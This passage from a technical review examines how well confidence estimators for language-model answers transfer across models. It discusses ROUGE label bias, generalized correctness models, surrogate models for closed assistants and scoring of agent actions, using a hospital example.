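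Estimators that read a model's internal states do not have this advantage. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, training four kinds of detector on two of the families and testing them on the third. The average AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, reached about 0.7 on the same models. An internal state is a list of numbers, and the hundredth number in one model has no fixed relation to the hundredth in another, but the number of different meanings among five replies means the same thing for any model.

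Deng and colleagues raised the figure for unseen families to about 0.8 by describing how the internal states relate to one another instead of using the raw numbers. Customers of a closed assistant cannot use this method because they cannot see the states. Stated confidence can be read from text, but in the same tests it averaged only 0.52 to 0.55 on open models, although it had been the best untrained signal on GPT-4. An estimator that gave it a large weight because it worked well on GPT-4 might do badly on a model that states its confidence less reliably. Pedapati and colleagues did not use stated confidence as a feature, which may have made transfer easier.

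### The dispute over ROUGE labels

All the question-answering AUROCs in Pedapati and colleagues' paper depend on labels produced by word overlap. In the common version, ROUGE-L, if the longest word sequence that the two texts share has L words, the score is

2L ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *The Illusion of Progress*. In one example, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". Because the reply has 12 words, it scores only 2/13, or 0.15, and fails the threshold of 0.3. In another example, about the number of episodes in a television season, the reply "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes. By the same rule, "50 mg" would count as correct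 where the reference is "5 mg".

Janiak and colleagues labelled answers from newer Llama and Mistral models twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini to judge meaning. ROUGE marked 8 per cent of the Mistral model's NQ answers as correct, while the judge marked 39 per cent as correct. The choice of labels also changed how good the confidence signals appeared. The AUROC of one signal based on token probabilities fell from 0.85 with ROUGE's labels to 0.58 with the judge's. The paper reports a 45.9 per cent drop because it divides by the lower figure, but the drop is 31 per cent of the original AUROC.

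Their most damaging result is that word count alone had an AUROC of 0.93 on those NQ answers with ROUGE labels, but 0.63 with the judge's. ROUGE penalises long answers, so any signal that detects long answers looks good at detecting errors. Pedapati and colleagues' estimator is exposed to this problem because it uses ROUGE both for the labels and for five of its features. Long replies tend to differ more in wording, which lowers their similarity to one another, and they are more likely to fail the 0.3 threshold. The same bias would affect every model, so it could make transfer look better than it is.

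The damage may be limited. Pedapati and colleagues asked for answers of fewer than five words on three of the four datasets and gave short examples on the fourth. When the reference is one word, an answer containing that word passes the threshold only if it has five words or fewer, so a model that follows the instruction avoids the length penalty. When Janiak and colleagues showed the models five examples of short answers, the AUROC of length on the Llama model was almost the same with both sets of labels, at 0.69 and 0.67. A large gap remained on the Mistral model, at 0.87 and 0.69.

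Semantic entropy was the most stable signal in Janiak and colleagues' tests. With the short examples, its AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.73 on Mistral and rose from 0.74 to 0.77 on Llama. Pedapati and colleagues' estimator uses counts of semantic sets, which are closely related to semantic entropy, but the features with the largest weights are mostly lexical similarities, which Janiak and colleagues did not test.

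People also checked 200 answers and agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE. But the answers were chosen because ROUGE and the judge disagreed about them, so the result does not give ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers.

Pedapati and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE makes mistakes, and they repeated part of their evaluation with GPT-4 scoring how similar each output was to the reference. Their estimator's AUROC rose slightly, to between 0.61 and 0.81, and it still beat the untrained signals or came close to the best of them. This check covered only the two summarisation datasets, and only estimators applied to the models whose answers they were trained on. Nobody has recalculated the transfer results for question answering with better labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives another reason to do so, because it found that noisy labels reduced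 detectors' performance on answers drawn from retrieved documents.

### AUARC figures that cannot all be right

The latest version of the paper also reports AUARC after transfer, and some of the figures for SQuAD are impossible. If a share a of a model's answers are correct, a perfect estimator keeps only correct answers until it has kept a share a of the total. After that, wrong answers start to come in, and the accuracy at coverage c is a/c. The highest possible AUARC is therefore

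a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a(1 − ln a).

For Llama-2-13b on SQuAD, the untrained signals have AUARCs between 0.28 and 0.37. One of them, the number of semantic sets, has an AUARC of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.65, so it ranks answers better than chance. Such a signal should normally have an AUARC at least as high as the model's base accuracy, so that accuracy is probably no higher than 0.30. The highest possible AUARC would then be about 0.66, but the paper reports 0.68 for Llama-2-13b's own estimator.

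The figures for the transferred estimators are even harder to explain. On the same target, Llama-2-13b, the estimator trained on GPT-4's answers has an AUARC of 0.65, while those trained on Flan-UL2's and Mistral-7B's have 0.89 and 0.90. An AUARC of 0.90 would require Llama-2-13b to be right at least 59 per cent of the time. The three estimators have nearly equal AUROCs (0.81, 0.79 and 0.82), so it is hard to believe that their AUARCs would differ this much on one set of answers. Some of the figures may come from different answers or different labels. Until someone recomputes the SQuAD AUARCs, they can't be used as evidence for or against transfer.

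The other three datasets show no such contradiction. On the open models, transferred estimators have AUARCs within 0.03 of the target's own estimator. On GPT-4 they lose between 0.02 and 0.06, somewhat more than expected from the AUROCs. On TriviaQA, the estimator trained on Flan-UL2 has an AUARC of 0.83 on GPT-4, below the 0.85 for GPT-4's stated confidence, which requires no training.

### How far the result reaches

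The question-answering tests used very short answers. The contradiction check needs at least two sentences, so it contributed nothing, and the estimators effectively used at most ten features. A reply to a nurse about a drug interaction may run to several sentences and give the right dose but the wrong interval between doses. One label for the whole answer would not show that only part of it was wrong, and the tests do not measure how well the estimator would rank such answers.

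The transfer tests also stayed within a dataset. An estimator trained on one model's SQuAD answers was applied to other models' SQuAD answers, and Pedapati and colleagues expected transfer between datasets to be harder. Their feature lists suggest this is because the SQuAD estimators depend mainly on reordering the sentences of a passage, which is impossible with a one-line TriviaQA question. A newer method, from *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), also needs a separate classifier for each dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with detectors that read internal states. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, all the methods they analysed were close to random on unfamiliar data.

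A hospital therefore could not rely on an estimator trained on trivia. It would have to put its own kinds of questions to an open model, have pharmacists mark the answers, and train the estimator on those. Marking 1,000 answers from an open model takes as long as marking 1,000 from the hospital's assistant, so transfer saves the pharmacists no work the first time. It saves work when the hospital changes assistants and keeps its estimator.

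Pedapati and colleagues also do not report calibration error (ECE) after transfer. When an estimator judged the model it was trained on, its ECE on the question-answering datasets was between 0.01 and 0.06. The constant b reflects how often the source model was right, so there is little reason to expect the probabilities to stay accurate on a target that is right much more or much less often. A cut-off chosen on the source may therefore let through a different share of errors on the target.

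All the models in the study are now well out of date. Pedapati and colleagues expect the method to work on reasoning models, arguing that changes to the prompt could also disturb a model's intermediate reasoning, but they did not test this. The method may also need changes to run on today's closed assistants. Of the five replies to the unchanged question, one is generated by always taking the most likely token, one by searching several partial answers in parallel for the most probable whole, and three by random sampling with a `top_p` limit. A customer who cannot set temperature or `top_p` cannot reproduce that mixture. The replies would then vary by a different amount for reasons unrelated to their correctness, which would change the value of the most heavily weighted feature on TriviaQA and CoQA.

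### Features that shift between models

*BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measured shifts of this kind. Its detector uses 31 features computed from 28 to 30 replies per question, including semantic entropy, agreement between a direct answer and a reasoned one, and stability under paraphrase. The paper describes the detector as a black-box method, but the full version also needs token probabilities. A reduced version with 15 features needs only text.

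The detector was trained on Mistral-7B's answers to 7,617 questions from seven datasets. Its AUROC was 0.81 on the pooled datasets. When it was trained and tested on one dataset at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 on yes-or-no questions to 0.75 on questions about common misconceptions. Smaller training sets probably explain part of the difference. But the share of wrong answers also varied from 27 to 85 per cent between datasets, so a detector can score well on the pooled data partly by recognising which dataset a question came from. Recognising the dataset would not help a pharmacist whose questions are all of one kind. The labels are also imperfect, because an answer counted as correct if its numerical representation was close enough to that of a reference answer.

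Bera and colleagues compared the features on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For 7 of the 31 features, the average on one model was more than three times the average on the other. Most of these seven require access to the model's internals. This is modest evidence that text features are more stable across models, though a feature with similar averages on both models may still separate right from wrong answers better on one than on the other.

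Shifts in feature values may harm BEACON more than Pedapati and colleagues' estimator. Their estimator uses a weighted sum, so adding a constant to a feature changes every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. BEACON uses decision trees, which split answers at thresholds, such as an average similarity of 0.6. If almost all the target's answers fall on one side of a threshold, that split no longer separates them. Bera and colleagues propose rescaling the features for each new model using 50 to 100 unlabelled answers, and expect this to recover most of the loss.

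Rescaling would not correct a feature whose relationship to correctness reverses between models. One of BEACON's most important features, the entropy over clusters of similar replies, had an AUROC of 0.28 when used alone on the pooled data. Correct answers tended to have higher entropy than wrong ones, the opposite of what we would expect if agreement between replies signals correctness. The paper takes the weakness of single signals as proof that a detector needs many of them, but that does not explain a reversal. If the pattern comes from this mix of datasets or from Mistral-7B, trees that learned to rely on it could rank another model's answers in the wrong order. Bera and colleagues had not yet run the detector on a second model, and they call testing the text-only version on other models the most critical next step.

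## Training an estimator on the records of many models

Features such as the agreement between replies can shift from one model to the next, and collecting them takes many requests. A language model can instead serve as the estimator by reading the question and a single reply. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained one such estimator, which they call a Generalized Correctness Model (GCM), on the marked answers of eight models.

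### How the estimator produces a score

The main training questions come from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The eight models answered in their own words, with replies averaging 198 tokens. A separate language model, given the correct answers, marked each reply right or wrong, so the labels, unlike ROUGE labels, do not depend on word overlap.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, to predict whether a model's reply is correct. They used about 10,000 replies from each of the eight models. Each training example names the model, gives the question and the model's reply, and asks whether the reply is correct. The example ends with the label, "yes" or "no", which Qwen3-8B learns to predict. To score a new reply, Qwen3-8B is given the same kind of prompt without the label, and the probability it assigns to "yes"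 is the score.

This method uses the estimator's own token probabilities, and customers can run the estimator on their own machines. The estimator needs only the text of one reply from the target model, so it could score GPT-6 Astra's answers. Scoring took about an eighth of a second per answer.

The training method also encourages the scores to behave like probabilities. If the estimator gives "yes" a probability p, its penalty is −ln p when the reply is correct and −ln(1 − p) when it is wrong. For a kind of answer that is correct a share q of the time, the average penalty is

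−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. In practice, calibration also depends on the training settings. When Xiao and colleagues trained an estimator for one model and updated its weights after every single example, its ECE was 0.146. With an update after every 16 examples it was 0.025, so they used batches of 16 throughout.

### Whether a model is the best judge of its own answers

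Training one estimator for many models makes sense only if a model has no great advantage in judging its own answers. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found evidence that models lack the kind of private information that often lets people tell when they are guessing. After fine-tuning, Mistral-7B was better than Llama-2-7B at ranking Llama-2-7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct.

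Xiao and colleagues tested the idea more widely. In their largest test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which MMLU questions each of the two would get right. One version of the estimator saw the question and the reply, while the other saw only the question so that it could not check the reply against an answer it already knew.

| Estimator | Model judged | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and reply |
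|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When shown Llama3-70B's answers, Qwen2.5-72B judged their correctness far better than Llama3-70B did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5 per cent of MMLU questions correctly and Llama3-70B answers 78.3 per cent. When shown only the question, the two models predicted Llama3-70B's results about equally well.

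The paper puts more emphasis on accuracy, the share of the estimator's yes-or-no predictions that were right. In the question-only test on Llama3-70B, accuracy was 77.6 per cent for Llama3-70B itself and 78.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. These figures are weak evidence, because predicting "correct" every time would have scored about 78.3 per cent. The AUROCs are better evidence and support the same conclusion.

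There is also weak evidence of self-knowledge in these results. In the question-only test, the average AUROC was 0.755 when the models judged themselves and 0.743 when they judged each other. Averaging over both models removes the effect of one being the better judge overall. Two pairs of smaller models also did better when judging themselves, by 0.009 and 0.005. These differences are tiny and could be noise.

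Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, give a reason to take seriously estimators trained on other models' records. Two models usually succeed or fail on the same questions, and did so on about 80 per cent of the factual ones. A classifier that reads model B's internal states can therefore predict model A's mistakes fairly well by detecting which questions are hard for B. To remove this shortcut, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions, a model's own internal states then gave a better prediction, by about 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for three models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave no advantage in mathematics. Customers of a closed assistant cannot see its internal states, so they lose this small advantage.

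When an estimator can see the reply, it may judge its own replies less well than another model's. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B averaged an AUROC of 0.813 on their own replies and 0.830 on each other's. The error that led a model to a wrong answer is likely to also lead it to mark that answer correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a related bias, in which models were more confident in an answer, even a wrong one, when it was presented as their own rather than the user's.

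Fine-tuning might have hidden some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five models that had not been fine-tuned judge their own and one another's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, with AUROCs ranging from 0.79 on its own to 0.84 on Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B reached only 0.63 on its own answers. For choosing an estimator, the judge's ability mattered far more than whether it had written the answers.

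### Models left out of training

The eight source models were four sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-8B itself, two Llama models and Google's Gemma3-27B. On new questions answered by these models, the GCM scored higher on all eight than the estimators Xiao and colleagues trained separately for each model, with an average AUROC of 0.866 compared with 0.825.

To test zero-shot transfer, they applied the estimator to two models whose answers were not in its training data, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the larger Qwen3-32B. The table compares it with an estimator trained on each model's own answers, and with the probability each model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

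| Target | Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Target's own "yes" probability | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| Phi-3-mini | Estimator trained on Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| Phi-3-mini | GCM | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | Target's own "yes" probability | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-32B | Estimator trained on Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-32B | GCM | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The GCM beat the estimator trained on Phi-3-mini and matched the one trained on Qwen3-32B. It also stayed calibrated on new models, which Pedapati and colleagues had not tested. But the training and test questions came from the same exam set, and Xiao and colleagues chose the training settings with calibration in mind.

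Part of the GCM's lead probably comes from more training. It was trained on eight different replies to each question, so it had eight times as many examples as an estimator for one model, and both went through their data once. To check the effect, Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of estimator until they stopped improving and tested them on Llama3.1-8B, one of the source models. The single-model estimator's AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.894 and the GCM's from 0.890 to 0.912, which reduced the GCM's lead from 0.033 to 0.018.

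They do not report the same check for Phi-3-mini. More training might have closed the gap of 0.023 for Phi-3-mini's own estimator, since the gain on Llama3.1-8B was 0.037. A cautious reading is that the GCM ranked a new model's answers about as well as an estimator trained on 10,000 marked answers from that model. This would still be valuable to the hospital, because pharmacists who check 60 answers a day would need more than five months to mark 10,000.

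This is a small test of transfer because it covers only two models. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the estimator and five of the eight source models, so only Phi-3-mini comes from a developer not represented in the GCM's training records. Phi-3-mini is also small, which makes its mistakes easier for an 8-billion-parameter estimator to detect.

Pooling models also helped when Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison on Spider, a set of tasks in which the model turns an English request into a database query, rather than on exam questions. The general estimator, trained on six models, had an AUROC of 0.891 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.929 on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 0.838 and 0.901 for the single-model estimators. Both models were among the six, so this did not test transfer.

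### Where the skill comes from

An estimator can do well for several reasons. It may have learned which kinds of question models get wrong, how to answer the questions itself, which clues in a reply to use, or the tendencies of a particular model. Xiao and colleagues separated these explanations by training versions of the estimator on less of the input. The AUROCs below are for Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions.

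| What the estimator sees | Trained on Llama3.1-8B only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option (A, B, C or D) | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full reply | 0.857 | 0.890 |

More than half of the improvement over chance comes from the question alone. An estimator that sees only the question can learn only which kinds of questions models often get wrong, such as multi-step calculations. Training on eight models raised the question-only figure by 0.046, which suggests that models tend to fail on the same questions. This knowledge transfers easily to a new model, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

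Adding the chosen option raised the GCM's AUROC by 0.071. A single letter carries no stylistic cues, so the estimator must be using its own knowledge of the subject to judge whether that option is plausible. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points for the GCM and 4 for the single-model estimator. Training on many models' right and wrong choices apparently helped Qwen3-8B apply its existing knowledge.

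The full reply added another 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". That is probably only part of the reason, because the replies also contain explanations in which an estimator could detect mistakes. Some replies to mathematics questions include more than 1,000 tokens of working. If a closed assistant returned only a short final answer, the estimator would lose much of this information.

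Xiao and colleagues removed the model's name from the prompt to measure the value of identifying which model wrote the answer. They used the version that sees only the chosen option, because the style of a full reply might reveal the model. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847, though accuracy fell from 78.9 to 76.3 per cent. The small drop in AUROC is encouraging for transfer, since a new model's name gives the estimator no useful information. But all these tests used a source model, so they explain why the GCM works on a familiar model and only suggest why it works on an unfamiliar one.

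Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. They tested whether their estimator predicted errors just by recognising a question's topic, much as someone who knows a friend's error rate in each language could guess how likely she is to make a mistake without understanding a word. They kept the questions and labels in the training data but replaced the model's answers with wrong ones. An estimator trained on this data did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers, so recognising the topic explained only part of the original estimator's performance.

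### Reward models and question-only predictors

Two older kinds of model resemble the GCM. One is the reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce better ones. Developers normally leave the source of an answer out of the reward model's input, because an answer should not earn a higher reward just for coming from a model that is usually right. A confidence estimator, by contrast, should take the source into account. If two assistants give the same answer to a question the estimator has little information about, the answer from the assistant with the better record on such questions should get the higher score. Reward models also usually return numbers with no fixed scale, so a score of 3 does not correspond to any particular chance of being correct.

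An assessor predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. It is the same as the question-only version of the GCM. A hospital could save time by using one to send difficult questions straight to a pharmacist without asking the assistant first. However, the assessor's score would be the same whether the assistant recommended 5 mg or 50 mg.

### When the target knows more than the estimator

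The GCM partly solves the question itself, using its own knowledge, and gives high scores to replies that match its answer. This helps with errors that the assistant repeats in every reply. If the assistant always gives an outdated dose, for example, an estimator trained on the new guideline can still give that dose a low score.

An estimator with 8 billion weights may contain much less knowledge than the assistant it scores. If the assistant correctly warns of a rare drug interaction that was absent from the estimator's training data, the estimator could give the warning a low score and send it to a pharmacist, which wastes time but does no harm. It is worse if the estimator has learned the same outdated dose as the assistant, because a wrong answer would then get a high score.

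The GCM's results on source models of different sizes fit this concern. On MMLU, its AUROC fell from 0.894 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.878 for the 7B version, 0.844 for the 32B and 0.840 for the 72B. It was also lower for Llama3-70B than for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen3-32B, at 0.877, breaks the pattern. The estimator's limited knowledge may not be the cause, since the few mistakes a strong model makes may be hard for anyone to spot.

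Xiao and colleagues reply that a reward model would do no better than chance on questions too hard for it, whereas their estimator can use the record of models' past results. The question-only GCM predicted Llama3.1-8B's results with 72 per cent accuracy, which they describe as 22 per cent above random. Random here means a coin toss, which is a weak baseline. Llama3.1-8B is right more often than not, so always predicting a correct answer would also beat a coin toss. The AUROC of 0.781 supports their argument better because it shows that the estimator could tell harder questions from easier ones.

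But the fallback works for questions that most models find hard, and the objection is about questions on which the target differs from other models. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that the question alone is little help in predicting whether the target will be right in those cases. Where one model was right and the other wrong, their reported differences imply AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57 on factual questions, even for classifiers that read the target's own internal states. Their classifiers were much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, so the GCM might do somewhat better. Still, a strong assistant's advantage lies in the questions that it gets right and weaker models get wrong, and the weaker models' records are a poor guide to which questions those are.

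### New kinds of question

Xiao and colleagues also applied the GCM trained on MMLU to TriviaQA, whose questions have no answer options. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.895 for an estimator trained on that model's TriviaQA answers. The GCM therefore ranked the answers about as well as the other estimator, but its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023.

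They then recalibrated the GCM on 5 per cent of the TriviaQA data by fitting a smooth curve from its scores to the observed accuracy. ECE fell to 0.031 and AUROC stayed at 0.896. For datasets of this size, 5 per cent is about 700 answers, which the hospital's pharmacists would need roughly 12 days to mark.

An estimator trained on both MMLU and TriviaQA also ranked answers in each dataset slightly better than one trained on that dataset alone. On TriviaQA, for instance, AUROC for Gemma3-27B rose from 0.881 to 0.892. The effect on calibration was less consistent, and ECE on Llama3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers worsened from 0.029 to 0.046.

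The TriviaQA test used new questions, but its target model, Llama3.1-8B, was one of the GCM's source models. A hospital with a closed assistant would have both new questions and a new model, and Xiao and colleagues do not report a test of that combination. The change from MMLU to TriviaQA may also be an easy one, because both test facts that a model can learn from public text, while many of a nurse's questions depend on a particular patient.

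Another study gives a reason for caution on medical topics. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would choose the right option. On topics close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On more distant topics, they tracked how consistently the model chose the same option. When Qwen3.5-9B faced new topics in a medical exam dataset, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It was often confident on questions where it consistently picked the same wrong option.

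These models predicted their own results without first seeing an answer, so the GCM may behave differently. But the study shows how a trained estimator can appear to work well on a new subject while missing the errors that matter most to the hospital. A test on the hospital's own questions should therefore measure performance separately on wrong answers that the assistant gives every time.

A customer who can't train a model could put its marked answers in a prompt instead. Xiao and colleagues stored past questions, replies and labels, then gave the five most similar examples to Qwen3-32B, without further training, and asked it for a confidence figure. Its AUROC on Gemma3-27B's MMLU answers rose from 0.725 without examples to 0.796 with them. The GCM reached 0.865 on the same answers and ran about 20 times faster. The smaller Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with examples, so this approach seems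 to need a fairly capable model.

### How many answers could go unchecked

Better ranking should let a user accept more answers at the same risk. Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama3-70B, allowing at most 5 per cent of accepted answers to be wrong. The GCM gave 30.0 per cent more coverage than Llama3-70B's own "yes" probabilities and 10.8 per cent more than an estimator trained on Llama3-70B alone.

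The larger gain is less impressive because it is measured against Llama3-70B's own probabilities, which had an AUROC of only 0.584 and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The 10.8 per cent figure better measures what the other seven models' records added. Both figures also depend on knowing which cut-off gives a risk of 5 per cent. Xiao and colleagues could work this out because they had labels for the test answers.

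Every target in these experiments was an open-weight model, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The method could run unchanged on a closed assistant, but the paper has no results for one. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and includes closed models among its targets.

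## Using a second model to supply the missing probabilities

A customer without thousands of marked answers can still use an open model, called a surrogate, as a judge. The customer runs it alongside the closed assistant and uses the surrogate's probabilities in place of those the assistant's interface hides. These probabilities reflect the surrogate's own uncertainty, so they are informative about the assistant's answers only if the same questions are hard for both models or the surrogate can recognise wrong answers.

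### Borrowing Llama 2's confidence for GPT-4

In late 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude v1.3 returned token probabilities. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tested a surrogate for them on up to 250 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice sets, whose subjects included medicine, law and chemistry. GPT-4 answered each question and stated its confidence. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, answered the same question separately. The surrogate score for GPT-4's answer was the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own choice.

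The score measures how hard the question is for Llama 2. Llama 2 was not given GPT-4's answer, so the score was the same whichever option GPT-4 picked. If Llama 2 assigned a high probability to a dose of 5 mg, GPT-4 would get a high score even for answering 50 mg.

Shrivastava and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of confidence:

score = (1 − α) × GPT-4's stated confidence + α × Llama 2's confidence.

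| Score for GPT-4's answers | AUARC | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.805 | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Llama 2's confidence | 0.821 | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Mixture, α = 0.4 | 0.834 | 0.699 | 0.123 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.828 | 0.719 | 0.187 |
| Mixture, five samples | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.164 |

The paper's best result, 84.6 per cent, needs five samples from GPT-4 as well as the surrogate. The paper calls this measure "AUC", but it is the area under the accuracy–coverage curve (AUARC) and cannot be compared with an AUROC. GPT-4 answered 73.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so sorting its answers at random would average 73.5 per cent on this measure. Perfect sorting would average about 95 per cent, based on applying the formula a(1 − ln a) to each dataset, where a is GPT-4's accuracy. Stated confidence achieves a third of the possible improvement over random sorting,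 and the best mixture achieves about half.

Llama 2's confidence alone was hardly better than GPT-4's stated confidence, as measured by AUROC. On the medical exam questions it was worse (0.666 versus 0.716), but the single-sample mixture reached 0.731.

The mixture helps mainly because GPT-4's stated confidence was so coarse. It took only eight values across all 12 datasets and was 0.9 on half of the questions. A surrogate can rank answers that share a value. With α at 0.001, Llama 2's confidence does little except break ties, yet AUARC still rises to 0.830. This gain from tie-breaking makes the result more believable, because Shrivastava and colleagues picked α = 0.4 for its average performance on the same tasks, while tie-breaking needs no such tuning.

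The surrogate's confidence scores were less useful as probabilities. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, GPT-4 was right 94 per cent of the time, but Llama 2's confidence had an ECE of 0.37. With so few wrong answers, the scores must have been far too low to produce an error that large, and they were low because they reflected Llama 2's own weaker knowledge.

### Training the surrogate to imitate the target

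A surrogate can also score the answer the assistant gave. The software feeds the answer to the surrogate and records the probability or logit the surrogate assigns to each token, a procedure known as teacher forcing. This is quick because the surrogate does not have to generate any text.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, first train the surrogate to write like the target. Their method, DisAAD, uses 100 prompts, half from general conversations and half from the dataset used for testing. The target answers each prompt 15 times, once at a temperature near zero and 14 times at a higher one. DisAAD keeps the low-temperature reply and the nine acceptable replies closest to it in meaning. The surrogate, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights, learns to predict these 1,000 replies, while a separate small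 network learns to distinguish the surrogate's replies from the target's. The surrogate is also trained to produce replies that this network mistakes for the target's.

To score a new answer, DisAAD reads the surrogate's logits for the likeliest tokens at each position. It computes two kinds of uncertainty. One is high when several tokens have similar logits. The other is high when all the logits are low:

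K ÷ Σ(αₖ + 1),

where K is the number of tokens considered and αₖ is the logit of token k, with negative values set to zero. With two tokens, logits of 20 and 10 give 2/32, or 0.06, while logits of 12 and 2 give 2/16, or 0.13. Probabilities would hide this difference, because they depend only on the gap between the logits, which is 10 in both cases. DisAAD multiplies the two uncertainties at each position and averages the product over the most uncertain fifth of the tokens. A high average means low confidence in the answer.

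On GPT-4's answers, DisAAD had an AUROC of 0.81 for TruthfulQA, 0.70 for biomedical questions and 0.69 for TriviaQA. Semantic entropy had 0.50, 0.66 and 0.58, but Cui and colleagues computed it from replies sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which limits how much the replies can differ. Semantic entropy averaged 0.76 in Wang and Zhang's comparison, which used other models and a temperature of 1. DisAAD's lead may therefore be partly due to the low sampling temperature.

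Most of the surrogate's performance also did not depend on the imitation training. Without training on GPT-4's replies, the same Llama 3 model had an AUROC of 0.78 on TruthfulQA, so the training added 0.03. When the target was Llama 2 70B, Cui and colleagues could compare the surrogate with the target's own token probabilities, which scored 0.66, and its logits, which scored 0.72. The untrained surrogate scored 0.78 and the trained one 0.80.

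A surrogate that imitated the target perfectly would reproduce its P(answer | question), including its near certainty about an outdated dose. The small surrogate probably did better than the target's own probabilities because, as a different model, it did not share all the target's mistakes. Closer imitation could remove some of that advantage.

DisAAD doesn't need anyone to mark answers, but it is not zero-shot in the usual sense, because the surrogate must first be trained on the target's replies. Each new target requires about 1,500 replies and another round of training. Cui and colleagues ran their experiments on two to four consumer graphics cards, so the method needs only modest computing power. A bigger obstacle is that it requires setting the target's temperature, which the newest closed assistants do not allow. It also discards high-temperature replies that are too short (for example,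 under 15 words), which would remove many answers that only state a dose.

### Checking an agent's actions

Agents are models that act by calling software tools or running code. If a hospital's agent enters an order with the wrong dose, the order may take effect before a pharmacist sees it. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, use an open model to score such actions. The surrogate, usually Qwen3-32B, reads the same context and tool description as the agent, along with the proposed action. Nobody trains it for the task. The paper compares four scores:

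- The verdict is the probability of "yes" when the surrogate has to say whether the action is correct.
- Teacher forcing measures how likely the surrogate finds the values the agent filled in, such as a dose or a date.
- Request-PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much more likely the user's request makes those values.
- Tool-choice competition checks whether the surrogate prefers the agent's chosen tool to several alternatives.

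The formula for request-PMI is

log P(value | context with the request) − log P(value | context without the request).

Suppose the surrogate gives "oral" a probability of 0.6 with the request and 0.5 without it. The difference in natural logarithms is 0.18, so the request offers little support for this value. For a patient number whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.6, the difference is 6.4. Subtracting the log probability without the request corrects for common default values, which can look likely even when nobody asked for them.

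One test was AppWorld, where agents complete tasks in simulated apps by writing code. For one closed agent, the surrogate's verdict had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.788 for the agent's own assessment. For another agent from the same family, the two were effectively tied, at 0.919 and 0.914. When Google's Gemma-3-27B replaced Qwen3-32B as the surrogate, its AUROC for this second agent was 0.884, lower than that of the agent's own assessment. Zhao and colleagues do not name the agents, so a customer cannot tell which result is closer to their own case.

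Across five datasets, the verdict scored an average of only 0.022 higher than self-assessment. The gap was much larger on difficult programming problems, where a larger surrogate scored 0.825 and the agent's stated confidence scored 0.598. This test had only 139 solutions, but a gap in this direction is plausible because checking code is often easier than writing it.

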